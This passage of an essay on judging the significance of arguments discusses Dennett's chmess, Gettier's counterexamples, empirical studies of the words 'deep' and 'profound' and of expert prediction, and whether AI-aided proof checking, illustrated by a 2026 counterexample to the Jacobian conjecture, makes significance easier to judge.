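But it is unclear how many players a game needs before its truths are worth finding. If ten thousand people took up chmess next year, its truths would presumably become more worth finding, although its rules would be the same. Philosophers who work on a chmess-like puzzle already care about it, so Dennett needs a reason not to count them. His best reason seems to be that much of their interest comes from the careers and friendships they have built around the puzzle.

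In *The Fundamental Problem of Philosophy*, Persson borrows Schopenhauer's contrast between living for philosophy and living off it. People who live for philosophy do it for the insight itself, while those who live off it do it for things they could also get elsewhere, such as a salary, recognition or the kind of stimulation that chess provides.

To tell whether the people working on a puzzle want the answer, we can imagine offering them an envelope that contains the correct answer and a proof, for which nobody will get credit. Someone who lies awake wondering whether they are to blame for an accident would gladly open an envelope about moral responsibility. Someone who studies chmess only for the career or the fun would have no reason to open theirs, and might prefer that nobody did. The test isn't perfect, because people who love puzzles may want to know the solution anyway. But a question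 can pass it even if the answer is useless. Many people would open an envelope that explained why the universe exists, though few expect to do anything with the explanation.

### Betting on puzzles

A more practical defence of strange research is that nobody knows in advance which of it will matter. For his 1936 proof about logic, Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that later became the standard theoretical model of a computer. An official at the time who wanted useful results might well have cut funding for this work.

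Dennett partly agrees. He would let philosophers pursue a thousand projects, as long as everyone expects 995 of them to fail, and he thinks that neither a vote nor a dictator could pick the right ones. Pigliucci calls this a "shotgun approach" to knowledge and thinks that, since nobody can predict well which projects will succeed, the best plan is to give clever, dedicated people a modest salary and let them work on what they like.

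We remember Turing's example because it succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how often similar projects succeed. Some puzzles may also be more promising than others, even though nobody can predict perfectly which will matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of 1,000 projects will matter, and that outsiders find 40% of those five and 80% of the other 995 boring. A university that drops every project that bores outsiders will keep 202, of which 3 matter. Its success rate rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%, but it loses two of the five projects that matter.

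Whether this is a good trade depends on what the 798 abandoned projects would have cost, and Persson points out that philosophy is exceedingly cheap. So the defence seems right as advice to universities. It is less useful to a student, who has only one career, or to a reader deciding whether a particular paper matters. Pigliucci thinks practitioners are probably best placed to tell chess from chmess, but Dennett tells us not to trust their judgement.

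### One principle behind many facts

Dennett tests a question by looking for people who care about it. Other writers, including the English essayist William Hazlitt, have tried to say what might make an idea deserve that attention. In *On depth and superficiality* (1826), Hazlitt says that depth consists in tracing many particular effects to one general principle.

Hazlitt's best example is Isaac Newton and the apple. We are used to thinking that things fall downwards. Newton saw that the apple was moving towards the earth, and that it would fall upwards if the earth were above it. He could then explain falling apples and the motions of the planets by the same law. Hazlitt adds that a deep idea can become a commonplace. By his time everyone could say that heavy bodies fall because of attraction. But saying that they fall because of "a law of nature" would always have been a commonplace, because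 it is general without explaining anything.

Another of Hazlitt's examples shows the danger in this account. He had heard that an American woman died of envy because her sister had married a richer man. Someone suggested that this could happen only in America, where people had no aristocrats to envy and so envied their own relatives. Hazlitt thought this remark showed deep insight into human nature. It connects a strange event with a general principle, but the evidence is one piece of gossip, and Hazlitt says that we become certain of a principle only by seeing it repeated in other cases.

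In a passage from *Moral Depth* (1990) quoted in *Delving into depth* (Cova, Schöpfer and Bezat, 2024), Kekes agrees with Hazlitt that depth involves finding unity among apparently unrelated things, but adds that these must make up a large part of the world that is "important to us". A beautiful theorem that explained thousands of chmess positions at once would therefore fit Hazlitt's definition of depth very well, but it would not be deep on Kekes's account.

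Kekes requires only that a deep theory offer a possible way of understanding things, and his examples include Marx on history and Freud on the unconscious as well as Einstein on relativity. So a deep theory can be false, and a reader has to check separately whether it is correct. Deciding what is important to us is harder. Kekes admits that anyone who asks about depth has to decide "what is ultimately worth caring about". We can use his definition to see where we need to judge importance, but not to make the judgement itself.

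A philosopher's reputation for depth is also an unreliable guide. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *Is Philosophy Ever Profound?*, notes that George Berkeley denied that material objects exist and A. J. Ayer denied that there are moral facts. Both challenged something fundamental to their subjects, but people seldom call either of them profound. He suspects that they wrote too clearly, and that readers save the word for obscure authors whom they trust to be hiding some truth. If he is right, a short, clear paper will tend to get less credit for depth than it deserves.

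### Does philosophy have a point at all?

Persson raises a more general doubt about whether philosophy has an intrinsic point, meaning an end that its own methods are designed to reach. The obvious candidate is rational agreement about the answers to its main questions. Persson thinks philosophers probably can't achieve this, because their subject takes nothing for granted. Every argument has premises that somebody can doubt, and philosophers have no other discipline to pass those doubts to.

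Greater precision may not bring philosophers closer to the truth. Better scales get us closer to a stone's real weight, but when philosophers make a thesis more precise, they usually split it into several, and our shared intuitions are too coarse to tell us which is true. Persson compares this to following a path that keeps forking. The walker learns a lot about how complicated the country is. Persson counts this as progress of a kind, but regards it as a by-product, because people draw the distinctions in the hope of getting closer to the truth.

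Persson thinks philosophy can still have a point for a particular person. When arguments can't settle a question, people's personalities determine which view they take, so they can learn about themselves from the view they reach. They may also find something to live by. For instance, Derek Parfit argued that being the same person as someone in the future is not what matters, and Persson thinks accepting this could calm our anxiety about harm that may come to us.

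Agreement on the answers seems too high a standard for significance. Persson accepts that philosophers agree about many failures, but says such agreement brings us no closer to solving any notable problem. Probably nobody now shares Descartes's certainty that his idea of a perfect being must have come from something at least as perfect. But Descartes used this claim to try to prove that God exists, and anyone who believed in God for this reason would have learned something important from its refutation.

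### Ten coins

Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), the most famous refutation in recent philosophy, is three pages long. It challenges the view that a person knows something if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Gettier argued that someone can meet all three conditions without having knowledge.

In his first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he surely doesn't know it.

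The accounts of depth that philosophers have proposed for mathematics give conflicting verdicts on this paper:

| Where the account finds depth | Verdict on Gettier's paper |
|---|---|
| The people involved | Shallow if we count only the author, who was little known at the time; deep if we count the eminent philosophers who responded |
| The difficulty of the proof | Shallow, since a first-year student can follow it in minutes |
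| The explanation it gives | Fairly deep, because the case shows how to build others like it |
| The order it reveals | Probably shallow, since it took away a tidy definition and put nothing in its place |
| The connections it makes between fields | Probably shallow, since most of the work it led to stayed within the theory of knowledge |
| The consequences | Deep or shallow, depending on what we think of the literature |

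The verdict about explanation is the most encouraging, because we can build a counterexample from any belief that is justified but false, such as Smith's belief that Jones will get the job. We infer a weaker claim from it and arrange for that claim to be true for an unrelated reason. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, the coins in Smith's pocket make the inferred belief true, but he bases it on the coins in Jones's. The job and the coins don't explain why the counterexample works, just as the calculator keypad didn't explain why all those numbers are divisible by 37.

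The recipe needs beliefs that are justified but false, so only philosophers who allowed for such beliefs had a reason to care. *Supplement to Lectures on Gettier's "Is JTB Knowledge?"* contrasts the definition of knowledge as justified true belief with an older conception, which required deduction from self-evident premises. On the older view, Smith never came close to knowing, because a company president's word is not self-evident. Gettier's problem could arise only after philosophers began to count well-supported but uncertain beliefs as knowledge.

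### An enormous literature

Many philosophers responded to Gettier by trying to repair the definition, and one obvious way is to add that the belief must not rest on anything false. Smith's belief rests on the false claim that Jones will get the job, so this condition correctly rules it out as knowledge. But Ted Warfield has described a speaker who counts 53 people in the audience and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough. There are only 52 people, because the speaker counted one of them twice. The conclusion rests on a false claim, yet surely the speaker knows there are enough handouts.

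The repair also seems to count too many beliefs as knowledge. Suppose a driver looks at a real barn in a district full of convincing fakes, without knowing about the fakes. The driver's belief that this is a barn doesn't seem to rest on anything false, but many philosophers deny that the driver knows it. Examples like these led to new repairs, and then to new counterexamples.

All this could be evidence that Gettier's paper was fruitful. It made philosophers ask what knowledge requires besides truth and good reasons. Some decided that knowledge depends on whether the belief came from a reliable source, and others that nobody can define knowledge in simpler terms. But the same literature could be evidence of chmess. Dennett's example of a question that outsiders might not care about is whether "Jones's counterexample works against Smith's principle", and hundreds of papers about Gettier's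 problem address a very similar question.

Each reading may be right about a different part of the literature. The case of the ten coins should easily pass Dennett's test with undergraduates, while the tenth repair to the definition probably would not. Persson adds that a debate can be worth having as long as there is a reasonable hope of settling it, and can stop being worthwhile when the arguments become too contrived. The early repairs may therefore have been well worth trying, even though they failed.

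We can't find out which reading is right by counting papers. If a university opened a department of chmess and Jones's proof led to two thousand papers, each correcting the one before, the proof would have more consequences than most great philosophers' work had in their lifetimes. Giving more weight to papers with important consequences of their own wouldn't help, because those consequences would be further papers about chmess. Arana found the same circularity in mathematics.

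To get out of the circle, we have to say that some consequences are worth having, either for their own sake or for what people can do with them. One candidate in Gettier's case is an insight for anyone who wonders how knowledge differs from a lucky guess: a true belief held for good reasons can still fall short of knowledge. If that is worth understanding, the paper was significant before anybody replied to it. More replies of the same kind would not make the paper significant if neither this insight nor anything else that came of it is worth understanding.

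## How do readers judge significance while they read?

A referee may have a few weeks to judge a philosophy paper, and someone browsing a journal may give it two minutes. Neither can wait to see what the paper leads to, so both have to judge its significance from their impressions as they read.

### Effects and effort

In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber (2004) draw on the study of conversation to explain how people decide what deserves their attention. They say that information is relevant to someone if it combines with what that person already believes to make a worthwhile difference to their picture of the world. It can do this by leading to a new conclusion, or by strengthening, revising or overturning an existing belief. For example, learning that your train is half an hour late is more relevant than learning that it is a minute late, because you may have to reorganise your day.

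Effort counts on the other side. Other things being equal, information is less relevant the harder it is to process. In Wilson and Sperber's example, Mary dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken. She phones her host to ask what is for dinner, and the host could truthfully give any of three answers:

- "We are serving meat."
- "We are serving chicken."
- "Either we are serving chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46."

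The second answer is more relevant than the first because Mary learns everything she would from the first, and also that she can't eat the meal. It is more relevant than the third because she gets the same information without doing a sum. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures of content would give the last two answers the same score because both rule out the same possibilities.

Wilson and Sperber don't put numbers on effects and effort. They think we compare them intuitively, and that some comparisons have no clear answer. Not all linguists accepted the theory. In *A review of Relevance*, Levinson (1989) called the book that introduced it "bold and highly controversial".

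### When readers stop

Wilson and Sperber think we also understand what people say by looking for relevance. We try out interpretations in the order they come to mind, and stop when one is as relevant as we expected or when we give up. Their theory is about how we work out what a speaker means, not how we judge arguments, but it is natural to extend it to reading. On this view, readers carry on while a paper seems likely to be worth the effort, and stop when they have got enough from it or no longer expect to.

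If so, readers will sometimes dismiss important work very quickly. Suppose a paper spends fifteen pages introducing unfamiliar concepts and then uses them to solve an old problem. By page five, a reader has done a lot of work without changing any beliefs. Giving up is sensible if there are ten other papers to read, but a reader who gives up will probably never learn that the paper solves the problem.

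Readers also tend to be satisfied with a smooth answer to an easier question. Suppose someone wants to know whether it is fair that some people inherit fortunes. They read an elegant essay on why parents want to leave money to their children, and it explains several things they had noticed in their own family. They have learned something with little effort, so they stop looking for an answer, although the essay didn't address whether inheritance is fair.

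In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen argues that we use the feeling of clarity as a sign that we have looked into a matter enough, so someone who can produce that feeling artificially can make us stop inquiring too early. In *What do you mean by philosophy is not being clever?* (Greenberg and Taliaferro, 2011), Greenberg says that a clever argument may impress us at first and then look worse when we examine it, while a deep one may not impress us at first but is worth thinking about repeatedly.

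Difficulty can also count in an author's favor. In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber (2010) agrees with Schwitzgebel that readers trust obscure authors too readily, and says that they often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". Readers who trust an author expect the text to be worth the effort, and may blame themselves when they can't find the point. They could therefore judge the same obscure page worthless or profound depending on how famous its author is.

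### Muddy water

Difficulty may be part of being profound. Nanay (2021), in *Looking for Profundity (in All the Wrong Places)*, compares a profound work of art to a lake too deep for us to see the bottom. In his view, a work is profound if it resists every straightforward attempt to interpret it and makes us want to keep trying.

Nanay distinguishes profundity from ordinary difficulty. All our guesses about a murder mystery may be wrong, but we know what kind of answer we are looking for. We don't even know how to approach a profound work. The second half of the definition excludes what he calls the pseudo-profound. One of his examples is Damien Hirst's preserved shark, *The Impossibility of Death in the Mind of Someone Living*. He finds it puzzling but thinks nobody will lie awake trying to work out what the shark has to do with the title.

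Nanay's account is about art, and he uses it to explain why people call long novels profound more often than short stories, and seldom call comedies profound. It would be a poor guide to philosophical arguments, since Gettier's paper would hardly count as profound because it is short and everyone can see what it is trying to do. An argument can also seem deep because it is unclear, and readers can't easily distinguish this from real depth.

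### What people mean by "deep"

Cova and colleagues surveyed older accounts, including Hazlitt's and Kekes's. They also asked ordinary people what they mean by "deep" and "profound", in three studies of US residents recruited online.

In the first study, 212 people explained the words as if to someone learning English, described the opposite, and gave an example from their own experience. Three coders read the answers, agreed on a set of categories, and then separately recorded which categories each answer fell into. An answer could fall into several categories, and it counted as belonging to one if at least two coders had put it there. In a second study, the researchers asked new people the same questions and kept the 227 who passed the attention checks.

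The second study also corrected a weakness in the first, whose participants had just answered questions about what makes life meaningful. This could have put the idea of meaning into their heads. But about as many people mentioned it in the second study, which left those questions out:

| Something deep or profound... | Study 1 (185 usable answers) | Study 2 (221 usable answers) |
|---|---|---|
| affects the emotions | 34.1% | 31.2% |
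| has a meaning or message | 30.8% | 32.6% |
| makes people think | 27.0% | 37.1% |
| has a hidden side | 27.0% | 22.6% |
| brings knowledge or understanding | 10.8% | 27.1% |
| matters or is important | 8.6% | 8.6% |

When people described the opposite of depth, they most often used words such as "shallow" and "superficial" (54.7% in the first study and 65.8% in the second). Many also mentioned simplicity (24.7% and 42.8%). Art was the most common kind of example (35.5% and 28.8%), far ahead of science (3.8% and 6.2%).

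The second study also asked people to rate the experience they had described. Those who rated it as deeper also tended to say that it had an important message (a correlation of 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation) and that it had made them think hard (0.41). Ratings of depth were almost unrelated to how difficult the experience was to understand (0.08).

In the third study, 286 people saw twelve possible definitions, based on the earlier answers and on what philosophers had written. The researchers randomly assigned 139 of them to questions about "deep" and 147 to questions about "profound". Participants rated each definition from −3 to 3, chose the best one, and said whether each feature was necessary. These are some of the results for the last question:

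| Feature | Necessary for "deep" | Necessary for "profound" |
|---|---|---|
| Has a meaning or message | 84.9% | 82.3% |
| Makes people think harder | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| Is rich and complex | 77.0% | 56.5% |
| Gives new insight | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Concerns important questions about human life | 64.0% | 53.1% |
| Has a strong emotional effect | 61.2% | 63.3% |
| Is difficult to understand | 40.3% | 19.0% |
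| Gives one explanation for many different things | 27.3% | 24.5% |

Richness and complexity was the most popular choice for the best definition of "deep" (22.3%). For "profound", the most popular choice was a strong emotional effect (21.1%), followed closely by new insight (20.4%).

Cova and colleagues conclude that people think of something deep or profound as having a meaning that makes them think, helps them understand important issues, and so affects them emotionally. They take their results as evidence against Hazlitt's idea of one principle behind many effects, and against Nanay's view. The objection to Hazlitt seems fair if he was trying to describe ordinary usage. The objection to Nanay is weaker, because the researchers asked people whether deep things are difficult to understand, and Nanay says profundity is not the same as difficulty.

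People's answers also depend heavily on how researchers ask. Only 8.6% of people in the first two studies said, without prompting, that something deep matters or is important, and even fewer mentioned big questions about human life. When researchers suggested in the third study that deep things must concern such questions, 64% agreed. The percentages from the first two studies therefore reflect what came to mind first, which may not be everything people meant. People may also mention features that are typical but not essential. As the researchers point out, many people would say that games are fun, although some games are not.

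The studies concern how Americans use two English words, mostly for films, births, deaths and conversations. No participant had to read an argument and judge whether it was significant, so we can't conclude from them whether people are good at this. We have some reason to doubt it, since psychologists led by Gordon Pennycook found in 2015 that people rate some meaningless computer-generated sentences as profound.

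The emotional part of the concept is the most worrying for readers of philosophy. In the second study, feeling moved predicted ratings of depth better than any other emotion. A paper about the death of a parent can move us even if its argument is trivial, while an important argument about the meaning of "if" probably won't.

### Do experts do better?

Hardy thought that mathematicians learn to recognise significant ideas through years of practice. Philosophers may too, but no studies seem to have tested whether they can recognise an important argument at first reading. The best evidence about experts, which comes from medicine and biology, is not encouraging.

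In *Evaluation of Editors’ Abilities to Estimate Citation Potential of Research Manuscripts*, Schroter, Weber and colleagues asked ten editors at *The BMJ*, a medical journal, to predict how many citations each of about 500 papers would receive by the end of the year after publication. The editors chose between no citations, fewer than average for the journal, about average, and more than average. They made their predictions before publication and before meeting to discuss the papers.

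Individual editors predicted correctly for 31% to 54% of the papers. Since 57% of the papers received fewer citations than the journal's average, someone who predicted a below-average count every time would probably have beaten all ten editors. Combining the editors' predictions didn't help either. The Scholarly Kitchen (2022) quotes the published study's finding that "there is no wisdom of the crowd" among the journal's editors.

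Citations are a crude measure of importance, so another check is whether experts agree with one another. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki (2013), in *The Assessment of Science*, examined 716 published biomedical papers that two experts had each scored independently on a four-point scale. The two experts gave the same score 47% of the time, compared with 40% expected by chance, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.36.

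The experts' scores correlated more strongly with the journal's prestige (0.48) than with each other, which could be because prestigious journals publish better papers. But in a second set of ratings, the researchers compared papers that had each received between 90 and 110 citations. Experts were about ten times as likely to call such a paper "exceptional" if it had appeared in one of the most cited journals as in one of the less cited ones. They seem to have been partly judging the journal, much as Sperber's readers judge the guru.

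Some philosophers think people make too much of disagreement between referees. Lee, in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, argues that referees can reasonably disagree about how to interpret and apply the same standards. For example, one may value a new method, while another may care more about whether the result applies widely. Wray (2025), in *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat*, also denies that low agreement discredits peer review. These are good reasons not to treat all disagreement as error, but reasonable disagreement about standards would not explain why experts favoured famous journals among papers that were cited equally often.

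Paine and Fox (2018) found a more encouraging result in ecology. For *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, they asked authors where they had submitted their papers, and found that journals were less than half as likely to reject papers that later became highly cited as other papers. Editors in ecology may be better judges than those at *The BMJ*, or the tasks may differ, since it is probably easier to avoid rejecting a future success than to predict how often each paper will be cited.

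Together, these studies suggest that experts' judgements of importance are better than chance but not very reliable. None cleanly separates importance from other virtues, such as careful methods. In *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers?*, Thelwall and Hołyst compared physics referees' scores for these three qualities and wrote that no earlier study had tested whether journal reviewers could judge them.

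The closest evidence from philosophy comes from The Philosopher's Annual, which selects the ten best papers each year. Its editors say that they debate both the merits of the nominated papers and "the merits of these merits". This takes them months, even though a panel has already picked out the most promising papers, which suggests that a quick first judgement will often be uncertain.

### Four quick tests

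If readers tend to stop too early, it should help to have a few questions that take little effort and make them look for effects they might have missed. Here are four:

1. Would anyone deny the conclusion?
2. Which question does it answer?
3. What else would have to change if it were true?
4. What would we lose if we deleted it?

Suppose a paper on personal identity contains this paragraph:

> When a woman with advanced dementia no longer knows her own daughter, people say she is not the person she was. Yet the daughter still visits every Sunday, brings yellow roses, and calls her Mum. She does not act like someone visiting a stranger. So for the people who love us, who we are depends on more than what we remember.

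The paragraph has most of the features that participants in Cova and colleagues' studies associated with depth. It has a message, it is about something important, and it may well be moving. It is also easy to read, and nothing in it is obviously wrong.

Hardly anyone would deny the argument's conclusion. Its target seems to be philosophers who think that a person now is the same as an earlier person only if memories connect them. But even they can agree that the daughter sees her mother as the same person, and say that she is mistaken.

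The second test shows why the conclusion is so safe. The paragraph begins with the question of whether the woman is still the same person but ends with how her family thinks of her, which leaves both answers to that question open.

To apply the third test, suppose that before her illness the woman signed a document refusing certain treatments. If she is no longer the same person, it is unclear why the document should bind the current patient. This is a serious practical problem, but the conclusion does not affect it.

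Suppose the next paragraph argues that the woman is the same person because she is the same living animal. That argument doesn't use the daughter's visits, so we could delete the paragraph about them without weakening the argument, though we might lose a good way of getting readers interested.

A paragraph can pass the tests and still contain a bad argument. For example, the author could do better on the first three tests by concluding that a person can survive the loss of all their memories. Many people would deny this conclusion, it answers the original question, and it would refute the memory theory. But the daughter's behaviour doesn't establish that conclusion, since people can be wrong about who someone is.

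### Good arguments that fail

Each test would also reject some arguments that matter. Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" fails the first test, because nobody seriously denies their own existence. The argument matters because it shows that Descartes could be certain he existed even if a powerful deceiver tricked him about everything else, since he would have to exist to be deceived. So when a conclusion is obvious, we should ask whether anyone would deny what the argument shows about it, such as how certain it is.

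The second test undervalues arguments that raise a new question. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". To adapt his definition, something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. So our evidence seems to fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", although the two claims imply different colors for emeralds that nobody examines before 2100.

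Philosophers had long asked what justifies us in expecting the future to resemble the past. Goodman's argument led them to ask also which resemblances we should expect to continue, and why we should expect things to be green rather than grue. It doesn't favour any of the usual answers to the older question.

George Boole's work on logic could easily have failed the third test. In the 1840s he showed that we can treat reasoning with "and", "or" and "not" as a kind of algebra. A reader at the time might have said that nothing else had to change, since valid arguments stayed valid and people could go on reasoning as before. But in the 1930s Claude Shannon used this algebra to design electrical circuits. A reader applying the test can consider only the consequences they can think of, and people often recognise important work late.

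Gettier's paper is a problem for the fourth test because it contains two counterexamples. In the less famous one, Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith has a justified true belief that isn't knowledge. This case and the one about the ten coins each refute the definition on their own, so by the test we should cut each of them, but then no refutation is left. The test works better if we delete all the parts that serve the same purpose together.

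An argument that fails one of these tests may therefore still be significant, so the failure is a reason to look again. Failing all four is a worse sign. Descartes's argument fails the first test but does well on the others. It shows that something is certain, anyone who thought nothing was would have to change their mind, and much of his later philosophy depends on it. The paragraph about the daughter has nothing similar in its favour.

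## Does judging significance get cheaper as checking does?

Proof checkers such as Lean have made it easy to check whether many mathematical proofs are correct. If significance became as easy to judge, readers could find the important arguments without working through all the others. But there is an argument that easier checking will not make significance easy to judge.

### The argument from locality

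A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which must follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. To check that "q" follows from "p or q" and "not p", a computer needs only those three lines. The check doesn't depend on what p and q are about, or on what anyone else has published. A computer can go through a million steps one at a time, and once they pass, nobody has to check them again.

Significance isn't local in this way. Suppose two philosophers independently write the same paper, word for word, and one publishes it ten years after the other. If the first paper is correct, so is the second. But the first may have refuted a popular theory, while the second refutes one everyone has already given up, and nobody could tell which paper was significant by studying the text.

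We can set out the argument as five premises, some of them conceptual and some empirical:

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| 1. We can check a formal proof by checking each step separately | Conceptual, since this is part of what makes a proof formal |
| 2. Machines can check the steps cheaply | Empirical |
| 3. An argument's significance depends on what its readers know, on rival results and on later use | Conceptual, since significance is an argument's value to inquiry |
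| 4. These things keep changing | Empirical |
| 5. Only experts can keep track of them well enough, and their time is scarce | Empirical |

The conclusion is that cheaper checking doesn't make significance cheaper to judge.

The conceptual premises are hard to deny, but they don't show that judging significance has to take a lot of work. Whether a mountain is the highest in its country depends on every other mountain there, yet anyone can look it up in seconds. Whether a paper repeats an earlier one depends on the whole literature, and search engines have made that much easier to check. So the argument relies heavily on premise 5, which, even if true this year, could be false next year.

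Mathematicians who work with AI often expect something like premise 5 to hold, though this is an informed expectation rather than a measured result. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which describes AI-guided proofs in one branch of analysis, suggests that judging a theorem's importance may become more central as proofs get easier to produce. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) assumes that human attention and shared understanding will become the limiting resources.

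In philosophy, even checking has become only partly easier. Lean could confirm that "nobody is responsible for anything" follows from some premises about determinism, but not that the premises are true. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai contrasts mathematics, where a proof can settle a debate, with philosophy, where perhaps no fixed number of rounds of argument would settle every problem.

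### Checking that it is the right theorem

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that between checking a proof and judging its significance, someone has to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the question people were asking. Otherwise the computer may have certified a correct proof of something else, which would be a form of ignoratio elenchi.

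Their main example is a set of ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 with proofs in Lean. Lean checks the proofs, which are 379 times as long as the statements they prove, so a person has relatively little to read. But the statements use 218 definitions that are not from Lean's standard library, and an expert has to compare each one with the usual meaning of the term. Four weeks after the release, mathematicians were still arguing about whether one of the results refuted the conjecture it was supposed to refute.

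Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine could do this comparison, even in principle. To compare a formal statement with an informal question mechanically, we would first have to write the question formally, and checking that we had done so faithfully would eventually require an informal judgement. That is true, but it doesn't follow that a human must make that judgement. Language models can read informal questions too, and how well they judge them is an empirical matter.

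Their other point is more troubling. People who check a proof by hand have to understand what it is about, so they notice along the way if the statement is odd. The same probably goes for significance, because a referee who has worked through an argument line by line will usually have some idea of what is new in it. If a machine does the checking, somebody has to do that reading for its own sake. In this respect cheap checking could even make significance harder to judge. (Kallel and El Louadi admit that their evidence comes from two cases at one company.)

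### Three points that end up in one place

A counterexample from July 2026 refutes the Jacobian conjecture, which the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller stated in 1939. The counterexample lets us compare the effort needed to check a result with the effort needed to understand it.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to another point using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. Keller conjectured that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one. The first map would then never send two different points to the same place. The conjecture is easy to prove in one dimension, where the only maps that meet its condition are ones like 2*x* + 3.

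On 19 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a three-dimensional counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It sends the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse.

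You can check the three points by hand. For instance, the last coordinate for the second point is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The determinant takes longer but is routine. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on the proof checker Lean, says that someone had checked the result in Lean before he woke up the next morning. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated 20 July, independently confirms it with another proof checker, Isabelle.

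None of this explains why the map works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, posted on the blog What's new on 21 July 2026, Terence Tao called the verification "extremely quick" but said that the construction looked like "a massive miracle". The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, all of which must be zero. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients, so the map's three coordinates have 360 in total. One would not expect so few coefficients to meet so many conditions, and the formula does not show how they do.

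### What Tao's digestion adds

Tao starts from something familiar, which is multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Take this cubic:

*s*²*t* − *t*³/4 = *t* × (*s* − *t*/2) × (*s* + *t*/2).

We can choose any of the three factors as the linear expression and multiply the other two to get the quadratic. So three different pairs have the same product, and someone who knows only the product can't tell which pair we started with.

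But suppose we already know roughly which pair it was. Changing the pair slightly moves the roots of the cubic only slightly, so we can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor. (Tao requires that the two factors have no root in common, and fixes their scale so that we can't double one and halve the other.) We can therefore undo multiplication near any given pair but not over the whole space, as a counterexample requires. The three points that Alpöge's map sends to the same point correspond to the three ways of splitting the cubic above.

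The pairs form a four-dimensional space that is not equivalent to ordinary four-dimensional space, so Tao takes a three-dimensional slice of it. There are essentially three kinds of slice, and polynomials can relabel the points with three ordinary coordinates in only one of them. Tao proves this by calculation but admits he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

Like the better proof about the calculator keypad, this explanation replaces most of a huge coincidence with a reason. This kind of explanation can also lead to new results. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, uses a related geometric explanation by the mathematician David Speyer to build many more counterexamples, including a five-dimensional one in which twelve points typically go to the same place.

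The case supports premise 5 less than it first appears to, because the understanding also came quickly and with help from AI. According to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026), Andy Jiang used AI to find a geometric explanation and posted it one day after the counterexample. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations. This is hard to reconcile with the view that machines can only check and people must do all the explaining.

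Still, an explanation doesn't settle how much the result matters. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports two reactions. Abhishek Saha called the counterexample "a pretty big deal" and probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had played a significant role. Andrew Blumberg thought it much less important than a proof of the conjecture would have been, and compared it to a stone tablet inscribed "Cancer can be cured." We want to learn something from an answer, and we couldn't learn from the tablet how to cure anyone. Saha and Blumberg could both accept every line of the verification and still disagree about how much the counterexample matters.

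Tao's digestion partly resolves Blumberg's complaint, since we can now say where the map comes from. But we can't use Lean to determine whether the digestion teaches us enough to make the result important.

### Old theorems with new uses

The counterexample also changed the significance of older results. Mathematicians had proved years before that if the Generalized Vanishing Conjecture is true, so is the Jacobian conjecture. Before July 2026, this theorem offered a possible route to proving the Jacobian conjecture. Combined with the counterexample, it now shows that the Generalized Vanishing Conjecture is false. *An Explicit Five-Variable Counterexample to the Generalized Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) explains that the theorem doesn't show how many variables a counterexample needs, so somebody still had to find one.

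Something similar happened to work on the two-dimensional case. Kanel-Belov and Fedorov (2026), in *The generalized Dixmier conjecture and the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture*, recall that T. T. Moh proved the conjecture for two-dimensional maps of degree up to 100, and that others later extended this to every degree below 108. These results once looked like a modest start on a general theorem. The general theorem has since turned out to be false, and *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) confirms that two dimensions is the only case still open. In July there was therefore reason to reconsider how important Moh's proof is, though no need to check it again.

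This is good evidence for premise 4. So are the cases of Hume's *Treatise*, Boole's algebra and Kronecker's theory, whose importance became clear only long after they appeared. Researchers who study citations call papers that are recognized late "sleeping beauties". But famous examples don't show how common late recognition is, and many neglected papers are probably neglected for good reason.

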